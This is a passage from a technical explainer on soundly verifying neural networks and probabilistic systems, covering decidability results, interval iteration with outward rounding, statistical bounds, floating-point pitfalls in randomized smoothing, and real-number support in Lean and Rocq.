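which is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes every sum of the first kind 1/2 and every output of the second kind 0. A verifier that quickly settled every question about ReLU networks would therefore quickly solve all such puzzles, and few researchers expect a fast method to exist.

Networks used in practice are often easier to verify than the worst case. In the same 2017 work, Katz and colleagues verified properties of collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network has 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of active and inactive neurons, but a verifier can rule out huge numbers of them at once.

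These results cover a network that runs once. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) cites work showing that some questions become undecidable when a ReLU network acts as an agent that repeatedly interacts with its environment. It also cites an undecidability result for certain graph neural networks, which take sets of connected items as input.

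### Sigmoid and tanh networks

Sigmoid and tanh neurons use the exponential function:

σ(x) = e^x / (e^x + 1)

tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)).

Tarski's theorem doesn't cover e^x. Tarski asked whether real arithmetic stays decidable when the exponential function is added, and the question has been open since the 1950s.

Isac and colleagues studied networks with rational weights and four kinds of neuron: ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common NLReLU, which computes ln(ReLU(x) + 1). They asked whether some input and its output satisfy a given condition, such as a violation of a safety rule. They proved that a program that always answers this correctly exists if and only if real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable, which is Tarski's question.

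One half of the proof is short. If a program could decide real arithmetic with exponentials, a verifier could replace each equation y = σ(x) by

(e^x + 1) × y = e^x

and do something similar for the other neurons. It could then pass the whole question to that program.

The other half shows that a verifier for these networks could decide any statement about real arithmetic with exponentials. It builds logarithms out of neurons. For x ≥ 1, ln x is just NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, take the number a for which σ(a) = x and the number b for which tanh(b) = x. Then

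ln x = a − 2b + NLReLU(x).

At x = 1/2, for instance, a = 0, 2b = ln 3 and NLReLU(1/2) = ln 1.5, so the result is ln 1.5 − ln 3 = −ln 2, as it should be. The network receives a and b as inputs, and the condition requires both neurons to output x, so the network doesn't have to invert σ or tanh.

Logarithms then define multiplication, because ln(uv) = ln u + ln v for positive numbers. They also define the function e^(1/(1 + x²)). Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had already shown that if arithmetic with this function is decidable, so is arithmetic with e^x.

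The second half of the proof depends on NLReLU. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh neurons, a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable, but the converse is unproved, so verification of these networks could be decidable even if the answer is no. Isac and colleagues also report that verification is already known to be decidable for sigmoidal networks with a single hidden layer.

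The equivalence also has little bearing on a typical robustness claim. The questions in the proof use unbounded inputs and exact equations between outputs, whereas a robustness claim has bounded inputs and a few inequalities. To check a claim that a margin is never negative on a box of inputs, a program can search in parallel for an input with a negative margin and for a proof that all margins are positive. One search succeeds unless the smallest margin in the box is exactly zero. The smallest margin is a computable real, so this is the same obstacle as in comparing two computable reals.

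### How Schanuel's conjecture would help

Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that real arithmetic with e^x is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture about numbers and their exponentials is true. *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, by Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, explains how the decision procedure works.

Its core task is to confirm that there are real numbers x₁, …, xₙ with

p(x₁, …, xₙ, e^x₁, …, e^xₙ) = 0,

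where p is a polynomial with integer coefficients. If a solution exists, there is also one that n further equations of the same type pin down as an isolated point. The program goes through possible sets of equations and approximates their isolated solutions with Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess. At the right point, p comes out as 0.000… to as many digits as the program computes. The program must then prove that p is exactly zero there. According to Schanuel's conjecture, an exact zero always has an algebraic explanation, which the program can find by searching.

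If the conjecture is false, the program may search forever on some questions, but every answer it gives is still correct. A verifier could therefore use the program today without risking a false proof, though without a guarantee that it would finish.

Karimov and colleagues explain that a positive answer to Tarski's question is equivalent to a statement weaker than the full conjecture. The weaker statement is that, from p and the equations that pin down the point, a program can compute a whole number η such that p is exactly zero at the point if its absolute value there is at most 1/η. For algebraic numbers, such a gap around zero follows from the size of the coefficients. With exponentials, mathematicians know that a suitable η always exists, but not how to compute it.

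*On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) proves that, if Schanuel's conjecture is true, axioms that can be described briefly determine every true statement about real arithmetic with e^x. The axioms are the usual rules for exponentials, the fact that the exponential function is its own derivative, and the principle that every non-empty set definable by a formula has a least upper bound if it has an upper bound. A program could list their consequences until it reached either a given statement or its negation. The axioms are true of the real numbers even if the conjecture is false, so again only the program's halting depends on the conjecture.

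### Has AI settled either question?

Schanuel's conjecture and Tarski's question do not seem to be among the many old problems that AI solved in autumn 2026. The newsletter thezvi describes the largest batch of results, 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October after a model had tried about 4,000 problems. Neither problem is among the headline results it describes.

The November paper by D'Aquino and Eterović came after that release and treats Schanuel's conjecture as unproved. The evidence on Tarski's question is from September, when *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) gave the decidability of real arithmetic with e^x as a conjecture. A proof of the weaker statement would answer the question even with Schanuel's conjecture still open, so the November paper doesn't rule out a recent solution. But none appears to have been published as of early December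 2026.

### Why sine is different

Isac and colleagues cite a proof that real arithmetic becomes undecidable if it includes e^x, sine, ln 2 and π. Sine causes the problem because it repeats forever. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so adding it to a statement about real numbers restricts x to whole numbers. Such statements can therefore express whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no program can always answer that question.

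The same method works for networks with sine neurons if the inputs are unbounded and the property can include polynomial equations. π doesn't have to be a weight, because the property can require one input p to satisfy 3 < p < 4 and sin(p) = 0, which forces p to be π. If the property also requires sin(t) = 0 for another input t, then t/p must be an integer.

The exponential function never repeats, so it can't be used to pick out the whole numbers this way. Sine on a bounded range can't either, because it has only finitely many zeros there. If an image's pixels all lie between 0 and 1, the inputs to each sine neuron are bounded too, so this undecidability argument fails.

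### Allowing a small error

In *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) avoid these difficulties by letting the program be imprecise near the boundary. The program receives a formula describing a violation, limits on every variable, and a tolerance δ > 0. It relaxes the formula by replacing each condition of the form t > 0 with t > −δ, and each t ≥ 0 with t ≥ −δ. It then always halts with one of two answers:

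- "Unsatisfiable" means that no values satisfy the original formula, so the safety claim is true.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that some values satisfy the relaxed formula.

The functions in the formula only need to be computable, so sigmoid, tanh and sine are all allowed. If the relaxed formula has a solution and the original one doesn't, both answers are correct and the program may give either. This is the same approximate comparison as before, applied to a whole region of inputs.

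A two-neuron sigmoid network shows what each answer is worth. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = σ(x) + σ(−x).

Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the output is always exactly 1. Suppose first that the claim is y ≤ 1.1, so the program looks for an input with y > 1.1. It can use interval arithmetic on small pieces of the input range. On a piece from c to d, the upper bound on y is

σ(d) + σ(−c) = 1 + σ(d) − σ(c),

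which is less than 1 + (d − c)/4, because the slope of σ is never above 1/4. If the program cuts the range into five pieces of width 0.4, every upper bound is below 1.1, and it can answer "unsatisfiable".

Now suppose the claim is y ≤ 1. It is still true, but the upper bound stays above 1 on every piece, however narrow. Every input satisfies the relaxed formula, y > 1 − δ, so the program returns "δ-satisfiable". It would return the same result if the network computed 1.0001 × σ(x) + σ(−x), whose output is always above 1, which makes the claim false. The result "δ-satisfiable" therefore doesn't show whether the claim is true.

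For the second network, a follow-up check can settle the matter. At x = 0 the output is 1.00005, and a program can confirm with a few more digits that this is above 1. For the first network no such input exists, and the interval method gives the same answer for every smaller δ. Algebra can help instead. Writing t for e^x turns the output into

t/(t + 1) + 1/(t + 1),

and Tarski's theorem covers the claim that this is at most 1 for every t > 0. Most networks don't simplify like this, because they combine many different exponentials.

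It also matters where the formula allows the error. If each neuron has its own equation, the relaxed formula lets every neuron be wrong by up to δ, and later layers can magnify these errors. Isac and colleagues describe a way to allow an error only at the end. They first combine all the conditions into a single output. For example, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 both hold exactly when

−ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−v) ≥ 0.

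The verifier then checks whether that output can reach −ε instead of 0. For networks with Lipschitz activation functions, including ReLU and sigmoid, this approximate problem is NP-complete. Allowing a small error therefore makes the sigmoid problem decidable, but it is still as hard in the worst case as the exact ReLU problem.

### dReal and a neural controller

The solver dReal, which Gao and colleagues released in 2013, implements this idea. It cuts the region into boxes, uses interval arithmetic to discard those that can't contain a solution, and stops when it has discarded them all or found a box small enough to justify the answer "δ-satisfiable".

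dReal is well suited to controllers, because their safety can depend on a condition at the edge of a region. For example, a system's state x might change at the rate x + u, where a one-neuron controller sets u = −2 tanh(x) and the state must stay between −1 and 1. The rate is 1 − 2 tanh(1), or about −0.52, at x = 1 and about +0.52 at x = −1, so the state moves back inside from both edges. To prove safety, dReal searches for a point on the edge where the state is moving outward or standing still. With δ = 0.001, even the relaxed formula has no solution, so dReal must return "unsatisfiable".

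Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to a simulated car that a neural network steers along a path. They ran simulations and used them to fit a function whose value falls as the car moves. They then chose a region where the function is below some level, containing all the starting states and no unsafe ones. They used dReal to search for a state on the region's edge from which the car could leave it. The sine in the car's equations of motion causes no trouble because the variables are bounded.

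In such a search, a result of "unsatisfiable" proves that the car never leaves the region, at least for the real-number network and the model of the car. If dReal returns "δ-satisfiable", the region may still be safe, but the designer has no proof and can try another region or a smaller δ. A designer who needs a proof should therefore look for a region with some margin at its edge.

### The floating-point version

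A deployed network has only finitely many possible inputs. If the network always halts and gives the same output for the same input, a program can decide any checkable safety property by running the network on every input. Tarski's question doesn't arise, because a sigmoid neuron in a deployed network is a short program that returns a floating-point number.

Trying every value works for a single 32-bit input, but two such inputs have 2^64 combinations, which would take about 585 years at a billion per second. A small image is far beyond reach. There are 1,065,353,217 different 32-bit floating-point numbers from 0 to 1, so a 28-by-28 greyscale image has

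1,065,353,217^784 ≈ 4 × 10^7077

possible values. Even if every pixel stays within 0.01 of 0.5, about 10^4470 images remain.

A verifier for the deployed network therefore has to rule out large groups of inputs at once, like a verifier for the real-number network. The PSPACE-hardness result for quantized networks shows that having finitely many inputs doesn't make this easier in the worst case.

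## How can rewards and probabilities be bounded soundly?

Some safety claims are bounds on a probability or a total, such as the chance that a robot ever crashes or the reward that an agent collects over time. Programs usually approximate these numbers by repeated calculation or by sampling. A sound result also needs a proven bound on the approximation error.

### Value iteration can stop too early

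The usual model for these questions is a Markov decision process. In each state an agent chooses an action, which leads to other states with known probabilities. A typical task is to find the highest or lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a given state, such as a goal or a crash.

Value iteration starts by giving the goal the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the average value of the next states, weighted by their probabilities, using the action with the highest average (or the lowest, for a minimum). After n steps, each state's value is the best probability of reaching the goal from there within n steps, so it approaches the true answer from below.

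Suppose that from some state the agent reaches the goal with probability 10^-7, fails for good with probability 10^-7, and otherwise stays where it is. Success and failure are equally likely, so the true probability of success is 1/2. Value iteration computes

v_(n+1) = 10^-7 + (1 − 2 × 10^-7) v_n, starting from v_0 = 0.

The first step gives 10^-7, so a program that stops when values change by less than 10^-6 stops there, with a result that is too small by a factor of five million. A program that stops when the value changes by less than a millionth of itself runs for about 912,000 steps and still reports only 0.083. Both tests fail because the value can change slowly while it is still far from the correct answer.

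According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular verification tools used value iteration without a sound stopping rule until about a decade earlier.

In this example, a program could solve v = 10^-7 + (1 − 2 × 10^-7)v and get exactly 1/2. But Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, reports that exact rational methods work only for relatively small models. Running value iteration on rationals is worse, because the denominator in this example grows by about 22 bits per step.

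### Interval iteration

Interval iteration runs a second sequence from above, starting with the value 0 for the failure state and 1 for all others and applying the same update. The true probability always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when they are close enough.

| Steps | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.9999999 |
| 1 million | 0.091 | 0.909 |
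| 10 million | 0.432 | 0.568 |
| 69 million | 0.4999995 | 0.5000005 |

The gap after n steps is (1 − 2 × 10^-7)^n, so it takes about 69 million steps to fall to 10^-6. By then, exact fractions would need about 1.5 billion bits each.

The upper sequence can get stuck if the model has end components, which are sets of states that some policy can stay in forever. Take a state with two actions. "Wait" stays put, and "try" reaches the goal or fails, each with probability 1/2. The highest possible probability of reaching the goal is 1/2. But the upper bound starts at 1, and waiting keeps it there, because each update gives max(1, 1/2) = 1. The lowest possible probability is 0, because the agent can wait forever, but its upper bound gets stuck at 1/2. The state in the first example is not an end component, because every step has some chance of leaving it.

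The program therefore has to remove end components first. To compute a maximum, it merges each one into a single state and keeps only the actions that can lead out. If no action can, it treats the merged state as a failure, unless that state is the goal. To compute a minimum, it gives every end component except the goal the value 0. This preprocessing uses only the graph of possible transitions, so rounding can't affect it as long as the program builds the graph before rounding any probability to zero. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) gives the more elaborate correction needed for games in which two players move at once.

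### Rounding the bounds outward

Interval iteration is sound in exact arithmetic, but ordinary rounding can push a bound past the true value. Hartmanns tested a small model whose true probability is 1/2 + 10^-18 and asked whether the probability is at most 1/2. Near 1/2, 64-bit floating-point numbers are about 10^-16 apart, so the true probability rounds to 1/2. The tools Storm and mcsta wrongly answered yes, even with methods meant to be sound. PRISM was wrong by default, and with interval iteration its answer depended on the chosen tolerance. PRISM and Storm both answered correctly when they used exact rationals.

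The remedy is for the program to round outward, as in interval arithmetic, when it converts the transition probabilities and in every operation. When Hartmanns added this to mcsta, the tool returned "unknown" for the test model because the computed interval contained 1/2.

Outward rounding can stop the bounds from converging. If the program in the first example rounds once per step in 32-bit arithmetic, the lower bound stalls at about 0.294, where the next increase is smaller than the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, and the upper bound stalls at about 0.893. This interval is correct but too wide to be much use, whereas in 64-bit arithmetic the bounds get within 2 × 10^-9 of each other. Because the bounds can stall, a program should also stop when neither bound changes, and return the interval it has.

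How much safe rounding slowed the computation depended on the processor. On an Intel laptop, switching the rounding direction for every state roughly doubled the running time when Hartmanns used the processor's own instructions, and increased it far more with C's standard function. On an AMD workstation, the slowdown was much smaller with one older instruction set and larger with another. Updating all the lower bounds before all the upper bounds needs only two switches per step, which made the time spent switching negligible. Newer processors with AVX-512 instructions can specify the direction in each operation, and there safe rounding added almost no time. Hartmanns also had to inspect the compiled code, because a compiler may reuse a result from before the switch.

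### A verified implementation

Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) went further in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* and proved such a program correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. They had reason to distrust paper proofs and hand-written code, because the published pseudocode of another sound method had an omission that caused problems on only one of 78 standard models, and mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards never finished on some inputs.

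One soundness proof for interval iteration first shows that the algorithm is correct and converges over the real numbers. It then replaces each real number with a floating-point number known to lie below or above it, and shows that every operation preserves this relation. The proof allows only non-negative numbers because multiplying negative bounds can break the relation. For example, −2 is a lower bound on 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound on 1 × 1. Comparisons can also be inconclusive when intervals overlap.

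The larger of two lower bounds is a lower bound on the larger true value, so the program can bound the value of the best action without finding out which action is best. No program can find an exactly best action in every case.

The final theorem is about code in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers translate into machine instructions. If the input is a valid model without troublesome end components, the two arrays the code returns enclose the true probability for every state. These bounds are valid no matter how many steps the program runs before it stops.

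The theorem does not guarantee that the floating-point bounds converge. It also does not cover the removal of end components or a small piece of code that converts mcsta's fractions into pairs of floating-point numbers.

Kohlen and colleagues tested the program inside mcsta on 49 problems, with models of one million to 100 million states. It reached a gap of 10^-6 on every problem and was about as fast as two unverified versions, one with ordinary rounding and one with directed rounding. The timings cover only the iteration. They did not time exact rational tools on these problems, but they report that earlier verified programs with unlimited precision could not compete with floating-point ones.

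### Checking a finished answer

A program can also check a proposed answer without repeating the whole calculation. By a theorem of Knaster and Tarski, if an update raises none of the proposed values, they are all upper bounds on the true probabilities. In the first example, one update lowers a proposed bound of 0.50001 by 2 × 10^-12, which confirms the bound in one step instead of 69 million.

Lower bounds need more evidence than upper bounds, because an update can leave a wrong value unchanged. If the only action in a non-goal state is to wait, an update keeps the value 1, but the true probability of reaching the goal is 0. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a number to each state that limits its distance from the goal. A state with a positive lower bound must have a finite distance. For a maximum,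 the path to the goal must also use actions that support the claimed bound.

These certificates work for every finite model, including those with end components. In exact rational arithmetic, the value 1/2 passes both checks in the first example, which proves that the probability is exactly 1/2. Chatterjee and colleagues built a certificate checker, proved it sound in Isabelle, and extended Storm's floating-point interval iteration to write certificates. They used these tools to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection.

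### Expected rewards

If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ below 1 per step, value iteration has a sound stopping rule. If the last step changed no value by more than d, and rounding in that step caused an error of at most ρ, every value is within

(γd + ρ)/(1 − γ)

of the truth. For γ = 0.99, this is 99d + 100ρ, so even here the error can be about a hundred times the last change. Researchers have formalized discounted value iteration in several proof assistants, including Lean.

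Interval iteration also works for discounted rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the discounted total lies between 0 and 100. Each step shrinks the gap by 1%, so in exact arithmetic the gap reaches 10^-6 after 1,833 steps. Discounting makes the two sequences converge even if the agent stays in an end component forever.

Without discounting, an initial upper bound is harder to find. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes an extension of interval iteration to this case. A simple initial bound applies if, from every state, every policy ends the task within n steps with probability at least p. The expected number of n-step blocks is then at most 1/p, so the expected total is at most n × r/p, where r is the largest reward per step. In the first example, if each step adds 1 to the total, the bound is 1/(2 × 10^-7), or 5 million, which is also the exact answer.

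### Estimating a probability from samples

When a model is too large to analyse or exists only as a simulator, a program can run it many times, count the failures and compute a confidence bound on the failure probability. The method gives a wrong bound with probability at most δ, which the user chooses.

The textbook formula for a confidence interval does not guarantee this. If 1,000 runs produce no failures, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if failure were impossible. The Clopper–Pearson method instead finds the failure probability p at which so few failures would have a chance of exactly δ. With no failures in 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, it solves

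(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05,

which gives p = 0.0029912….

This number must be rounded up. Rounding it to five decimals gives 0.00299, which is too low. If the true failure probability is just above 0.00299, the chance of seeing no failures and reporting a false bound is 5.006%, more than the promised 5%. The last digit of a floating-point result must also be rounded up. To get a safe bound, a program can take a rational candidate such as 0.003, compute an upper bound on 0.997^1000, and check whether this is at most 0.05. If it isn't, the program tries a slightly larger candidate.

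*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveys the default methods in existing tools. Five of eight tools used a sound method for probabilities when the number of runs was fixed, but only two of ten did when the user specified a precision instead. Many of those ten check the confidence interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This is unsound even with Clopper–Pearson intervals, because the interval's width depends on the same random results as the estimate.

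Expected rewards are harder to estimate because a rare but huge reward can dominate the average. If a run earns 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and nothing otherwise, the true average is 1. With 500 runs, the textbook 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, which is roughly the chance that at least one run earns the large reward.

If every reward lies between known limits a and b, Budde and colleagues recommend bounding the expected reward with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, replacing the largest 1.36% of the results with a and taking the average gives a lower bound, and replacing the smallest 1.36% with b instead gives an upper bound. Without an upper limit b, samples alone can give only the lower bound. This can show that an agent's expected reward is at least some value, but not that an expected cost stays below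 a limit.

### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can also certify image classifiers that are too large for the verifiers described earlier. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. The noise in each pixel follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. If the classifier returns class c with probability at least p > 1/2, the smoothed classifier also returns c for every image within a distance of

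σ × Φ^-1(p),

where Φ^-1(p) is the point below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. The program estimates p from samples, then has to round both p and the final radius down. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the amount of computation the method's main weakness, because using fewer samples means accepting more false certificates or missing more true ones.

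The theorem holds for any classifier, so it covers a deployed network, including its internal rounding. But the network's answer for one noisy copy must not depend on the other copies. A graphics processor whose rounding changes with the contents of the batch could violate this condition.

The noise is a more serious problem because the theorem relies on the fact that adding exact Gaussian noise to two nearby images produces sets of noisy images that mostly overlap. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that in floating point these sets can be almost disjoint, because rounding leaves traces in the last digits that identify the image the noise was added to.

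Their simplest example has a single pixel x and a classifier that outputs 1 if

(x − a) + a = x, with a = 210/255,

and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the output is always 1. In floating point, subtracting a often destroys the last digits of a small x. If the noise was added to a, those digits were already gone, so the test succeeds. If it was added to 0, the test succeeds only 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard method certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, although the smoothed class is different at 0, only 0.82 away.

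The trick also works on full images. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that received certificates of radius 3 for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although a misclassified image lay within distance 1 of each. A dishonest supplier could combine this classifier with an ordinary network so that the false certificates appear only on a known test set.

Their sound version works with integers. Image pixels are integers from 0 to 255, so the method rounds each noisy pixel to an integer before the classifier receives it. A program can then draw the rounded value without computing Gaussian noise in floating point. It draws a random 64-bit integer and compares it with a table of thresholds calculated in advance to high precision. If the random integer exactly equals a threshold, the pixel may be wrong, but for 100,000 copies of a typical photograph, the chance of even one such match is below 4 in a million.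 The program can also detect these matches and count them against the certificate.

The method assumes truly random bits, but computers often use pseudorandom ones. In tests on ordinary networks, it certified almost the same share of images as the standard method. On CIFAR-10, it took 9.87 seconds per image when it reused the same noise for all images and 31.7 seconds with fresh noise, compared with 9.82 seconds for the standard method. Reusing noise keeps each certificate valid, but several can then fail together.

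Other certificates can fail when a program measures distances. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) presents attacks that find misclassified inputs inside certified radii. Some of these attacks succeed even when the true distance, as well as the computed one, is within the radius. The paper proposes interval arithmetic with outward rounding as a defence.

Recent work on smoothing has not fully adopted these precautions. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) study systems that discard noisy images on which the classifier is unsure. They show that the usual formula can give false certificates, even in exact arithmetic, if it uses the share of votes among the remaining images instead of the share among all noisy images, including the discarded ones. But their confidence calculations use ordinary floating-point functions, and they state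 that they do not claim floating-point soundness. They kept the raw counts, so someone could recompute the bounds with safe rounding without running the network again.

### Very small probabilities

The probability of a long sequence of events is a product of many factors. If a language model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.1, the whole text has probability 0.1^1000. The smallest positive 64-bit floating-point number is about 4.9 × 10^-324, so under default rounding the product becomes zero after 324 factors. A program would then treat a possible event as impossible and could not distinguish 0.1^1000 from 0.1^2000.

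Directed rounding keeps the bounds correct, with a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of 4.9 × 10^-324. But software that replaces subnormal numbers with zero, as Murray found TensorFlow does, would change the upper bound to zero, which is too low. Khilji and colleagues avoid a similar mistake in their statistical tests by not reporting underflowed values as exact zeros.

Logarithms avoid underflow because they turn products into sums. The natural logarithm of 0.1^1000 is about −2302.585, which is well within the range of 64-bit floating-point numbers. However, 64-bit numbers of this size are about 4.5 × 10^-13 apart, so two probabilities that differ by less than one part in two trillion can have the same stored logarithm. Adding the 1,000 logarithms one at a time can cause a total error of up to about 10^-10, which becomes a relative error of the same size in the probability. If two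 logarithms are closer than their combined errors, a program can't determine which probability is larger.

A program can be more accurate if it keeps the product as a floating-point number between 1 and 2 and stores the exponent as a separate integer, so that the product never underflows. For 1,000 factors, the relative error is then at most about 2 × 10^-13. If the factors are rational, the program can compare the products exactly, and the denominator of 0.1^1000, for example, has only 3,322 bits. Probabilities that a language model computes with exponentials are usually irrational in exact arithmetic, so for these the program needs bounds on each logarithm.

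Probabilities very close to 1 also cause problems. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 − 10^-17 rounds to 1. Since Φ^-1(1) is infinite, a smoothing program could then certify an infinite radius. Storing the failure probability, 10^-17, avoids this.

### Claims that an interval can settle

Suppose a safety claim is that a failure probability P is at most c, and a program has proved that P lies between l and u.

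| Result | Answer |
|---|---|
| u ≤ c | the claim is true |
| l > c | the claim is false |
| l ≤ c < u | unknown |

The threshold may need rounding too. No binary floating-point number equals 10^-6, so a program should compare u with a value just below 10^-6 to confirm the claim, and l with a value just above 10^-6 to refute it.

If P equals c exactly, no interval with P strictly inside it can settle the claim, however narrow. In the first example, interval iteration would never confirm that the probability of success is at most 1/2, although the rational certificate does. It is therefore best to choose a threshold that leaves some margin between c and the expected value of P. If the requirement is a failure probability of at most 10^-6 and engineers correctly expect at most 10^-7, any interval narrower than 9 × 10^-7 will confirm the requirement.

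When the interval contains the threshold c, the program should report "unknown" and give both bounds, and a system that needs the proof before it acts should not act. Reporting the midpoint or comparing it with c would hide the uncertainty. Hartmanns found in 2021 that PRISM, Storm and mcsta all appeared not to check whether the interval contains the threshold.

The next step depends on why the interval is too wide. If the program stopped early, more iterations will help. If the bounds have stalled, the program needs more precision or a rational certificate. If the interval comes from samples, the program can draw more, but each repeat of the test at the same confidence level adds another chance of error. To keep the total risk below 5%, it could allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous allowance for each later test.

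## How do proof assistants connect real-number theorems to running programs?

The verified interval-iteration program is unusual because its theorem is about the code that runs. Most proof-assistant theorems about networks and rewards use real numbers, and someone has to link each theorem to a program separately. How hard that is depends partly on how the proof assistant defines its numbers.

### Real numbers in Lean

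Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, builds real numbers from Cauchy sequences, which are sequences of rationals whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. Many sequences approach the same number, so a real number in Lean is the class of sequences with the same limit.

This definition works well in proofs, but a program can't extract digits from it. Nothing limits how slowly a Cauchy sequence converges, so its first million terms could all be 5 even if its limit is 0. *Taming Real Numbers in Lean* (2026) shows that when a user evaluates the real number 2 in Lean, Lean prints the first few terms of one sequence (2, 2, 2, …) inside a placeholder.

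Lean treats comparisons of real numbers as "decidable", but only in a weak sense. In its logic, "p or not p" is true for every statement p, and the axiom Classical.choice lets a proof use whichever of the two holds but provides no method for finding out which. A mathematician can therefore define ReLU on the real numbers by cases (x if x > 0, and 0 otherwise) and prove theorems about it, but Lean can't run the definition. Lean's "decide" command, which proves a statement by calculating whether it is true, gets stuck when the calculation reaches Classical.choice.

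Algebra sometimes makes the calculation unnecessary. Lean's "ring" command proves √2 − √2 = 0 by cancelling the terms, without approximating √2.

### Floating-point numbers in Lean

Lean's 64-bit type, Float, used to have the opposite problem. Programs could calculate with it quickly, but its operations had no definition that Lean's kernel could use. The kernel is the small program that checks every proof, and is unrelated to the graphics-processor kernels described earlier.

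Since version 4.33.0, released on 10 August 2026, Lean's Float type has wrapped a logical model that defines each operation on bit patterns, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026). The kernel can therefore confirm by calculation that 0.1 + 0.2 ≠ 0.3.

Lean's floating-point model covers basic arithmetic, square roots, comparisons and most conversions to and from integers. The Lean Language Reference's *Floating-Point Numbers* lists the modelled operations, which don't include the exponential and trigonometric functions. The kernel therefore can't evaluate sin 0, and a proof about a sigmoid neuron needs its own definition of the exponential. Compiled programs use the processor's instructions instead of the model. Lean's developers have tested extensively that the two agree, but this doesn't prove that they always do.

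Proofs about Float also have to distinguish equality in Lean's logic from IEEE equality, which gives the opposite results for NaN and the two zeros. In Lean's logic, NaN equals itself because both sides are the same object, and +0 does not equal −0 because they are different objects.

Replacing the real numbers in a theorem with Float usually doesn't work. For example, Mathlib's matrix multiplication requires addition to be associative, so Lean rejects a product of two Float matrices.

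### Computing and rounding in Rocq

Rocq's *Library Coq.Reals.Abstract.ConstructiveReals* defines an interface for real numbers that a program can compute with, and all implementations of this interface are equivalent. A proof that x < y contains data from which a program can find a gap between the two numbers. As with all computable reals, a program can't test the sign of x in every case, so it has to compute ReLU directly as the larger of x and 0.

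In the online discussion *Artificial Algorithms* (GasStationManager, 2025), Bas Spitters explained that Rocq's standard library now builds its classical real numbers on the constructive ones and adds classical logic only at the end. The Incone library, which Konečný and colleagues used for their verified square roots, also connects real-number functions to programs that work on approximations.

Flocq, a Rocq library by Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond, handles rounding. As George and colleagues describe it, Flocq separates the format, which determines the available numbers, from the rounding operator, which maps each real number to one of them. A floating-point sum is then the exact sum, rounded. Addition and rounding are both ordinary functions on the real numbers, so a proof about rounding can use the usual theorems of real analysis.

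### One network, several kinds of number

Certigrad (2017) was an early attempt to verify machine learning in Lean. Its proofs about gradients used real numbers, but the program ran in floating point. TorchLean also models the floating-point arithmetic.

A TorchLean network definition works with any number type that provides arithmetic, comparisons and functions such as the exponential. TorchLean turns the network into a graph whose nodes each perform one operation, such as a matrix product or ReLU, and evaluates the nodes in order.

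Take a neuron that computes ReLU(wx + 1), with w = 2^-24 and x = 1.

| Number type | Result | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reals | 1 + 2^-24 | theorems about the real-number network |
| FP32 (reals, rounded after each operation) | 1 | bounds on rounding error |
| IEEE32Exec (32-bit patterns) | 1 | runs that include NaN, infinities and signed zeros |
| 32-bit intervals, rounded outward | [1, 1 + 2^-23] | bounds over a region of inputs |

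TorchLean also has affine bounds, which limit each neuron's value by linear functions of the input and so preserve some correlations that intervals lose.

Some of the links between these versions have Lean proofs. For basic arithmetic, square roots, minimum and maximum, George and colleagues proved that IEEE32Exec gives the same number as FP32 as long as no NaN or overflow occurs. An error bound for FP32 therefore also holds for IEEE32Exec in these cases. They also proved that, for the supported operations, the interval at each node contains the node's value. Another theorem shows that backpropagation, the method that computes gradients for training, gives the correct derivative over the real numbers if the rule for each operation is correct. So far, the translation from program to graph has a proof only for a limited class of programs.

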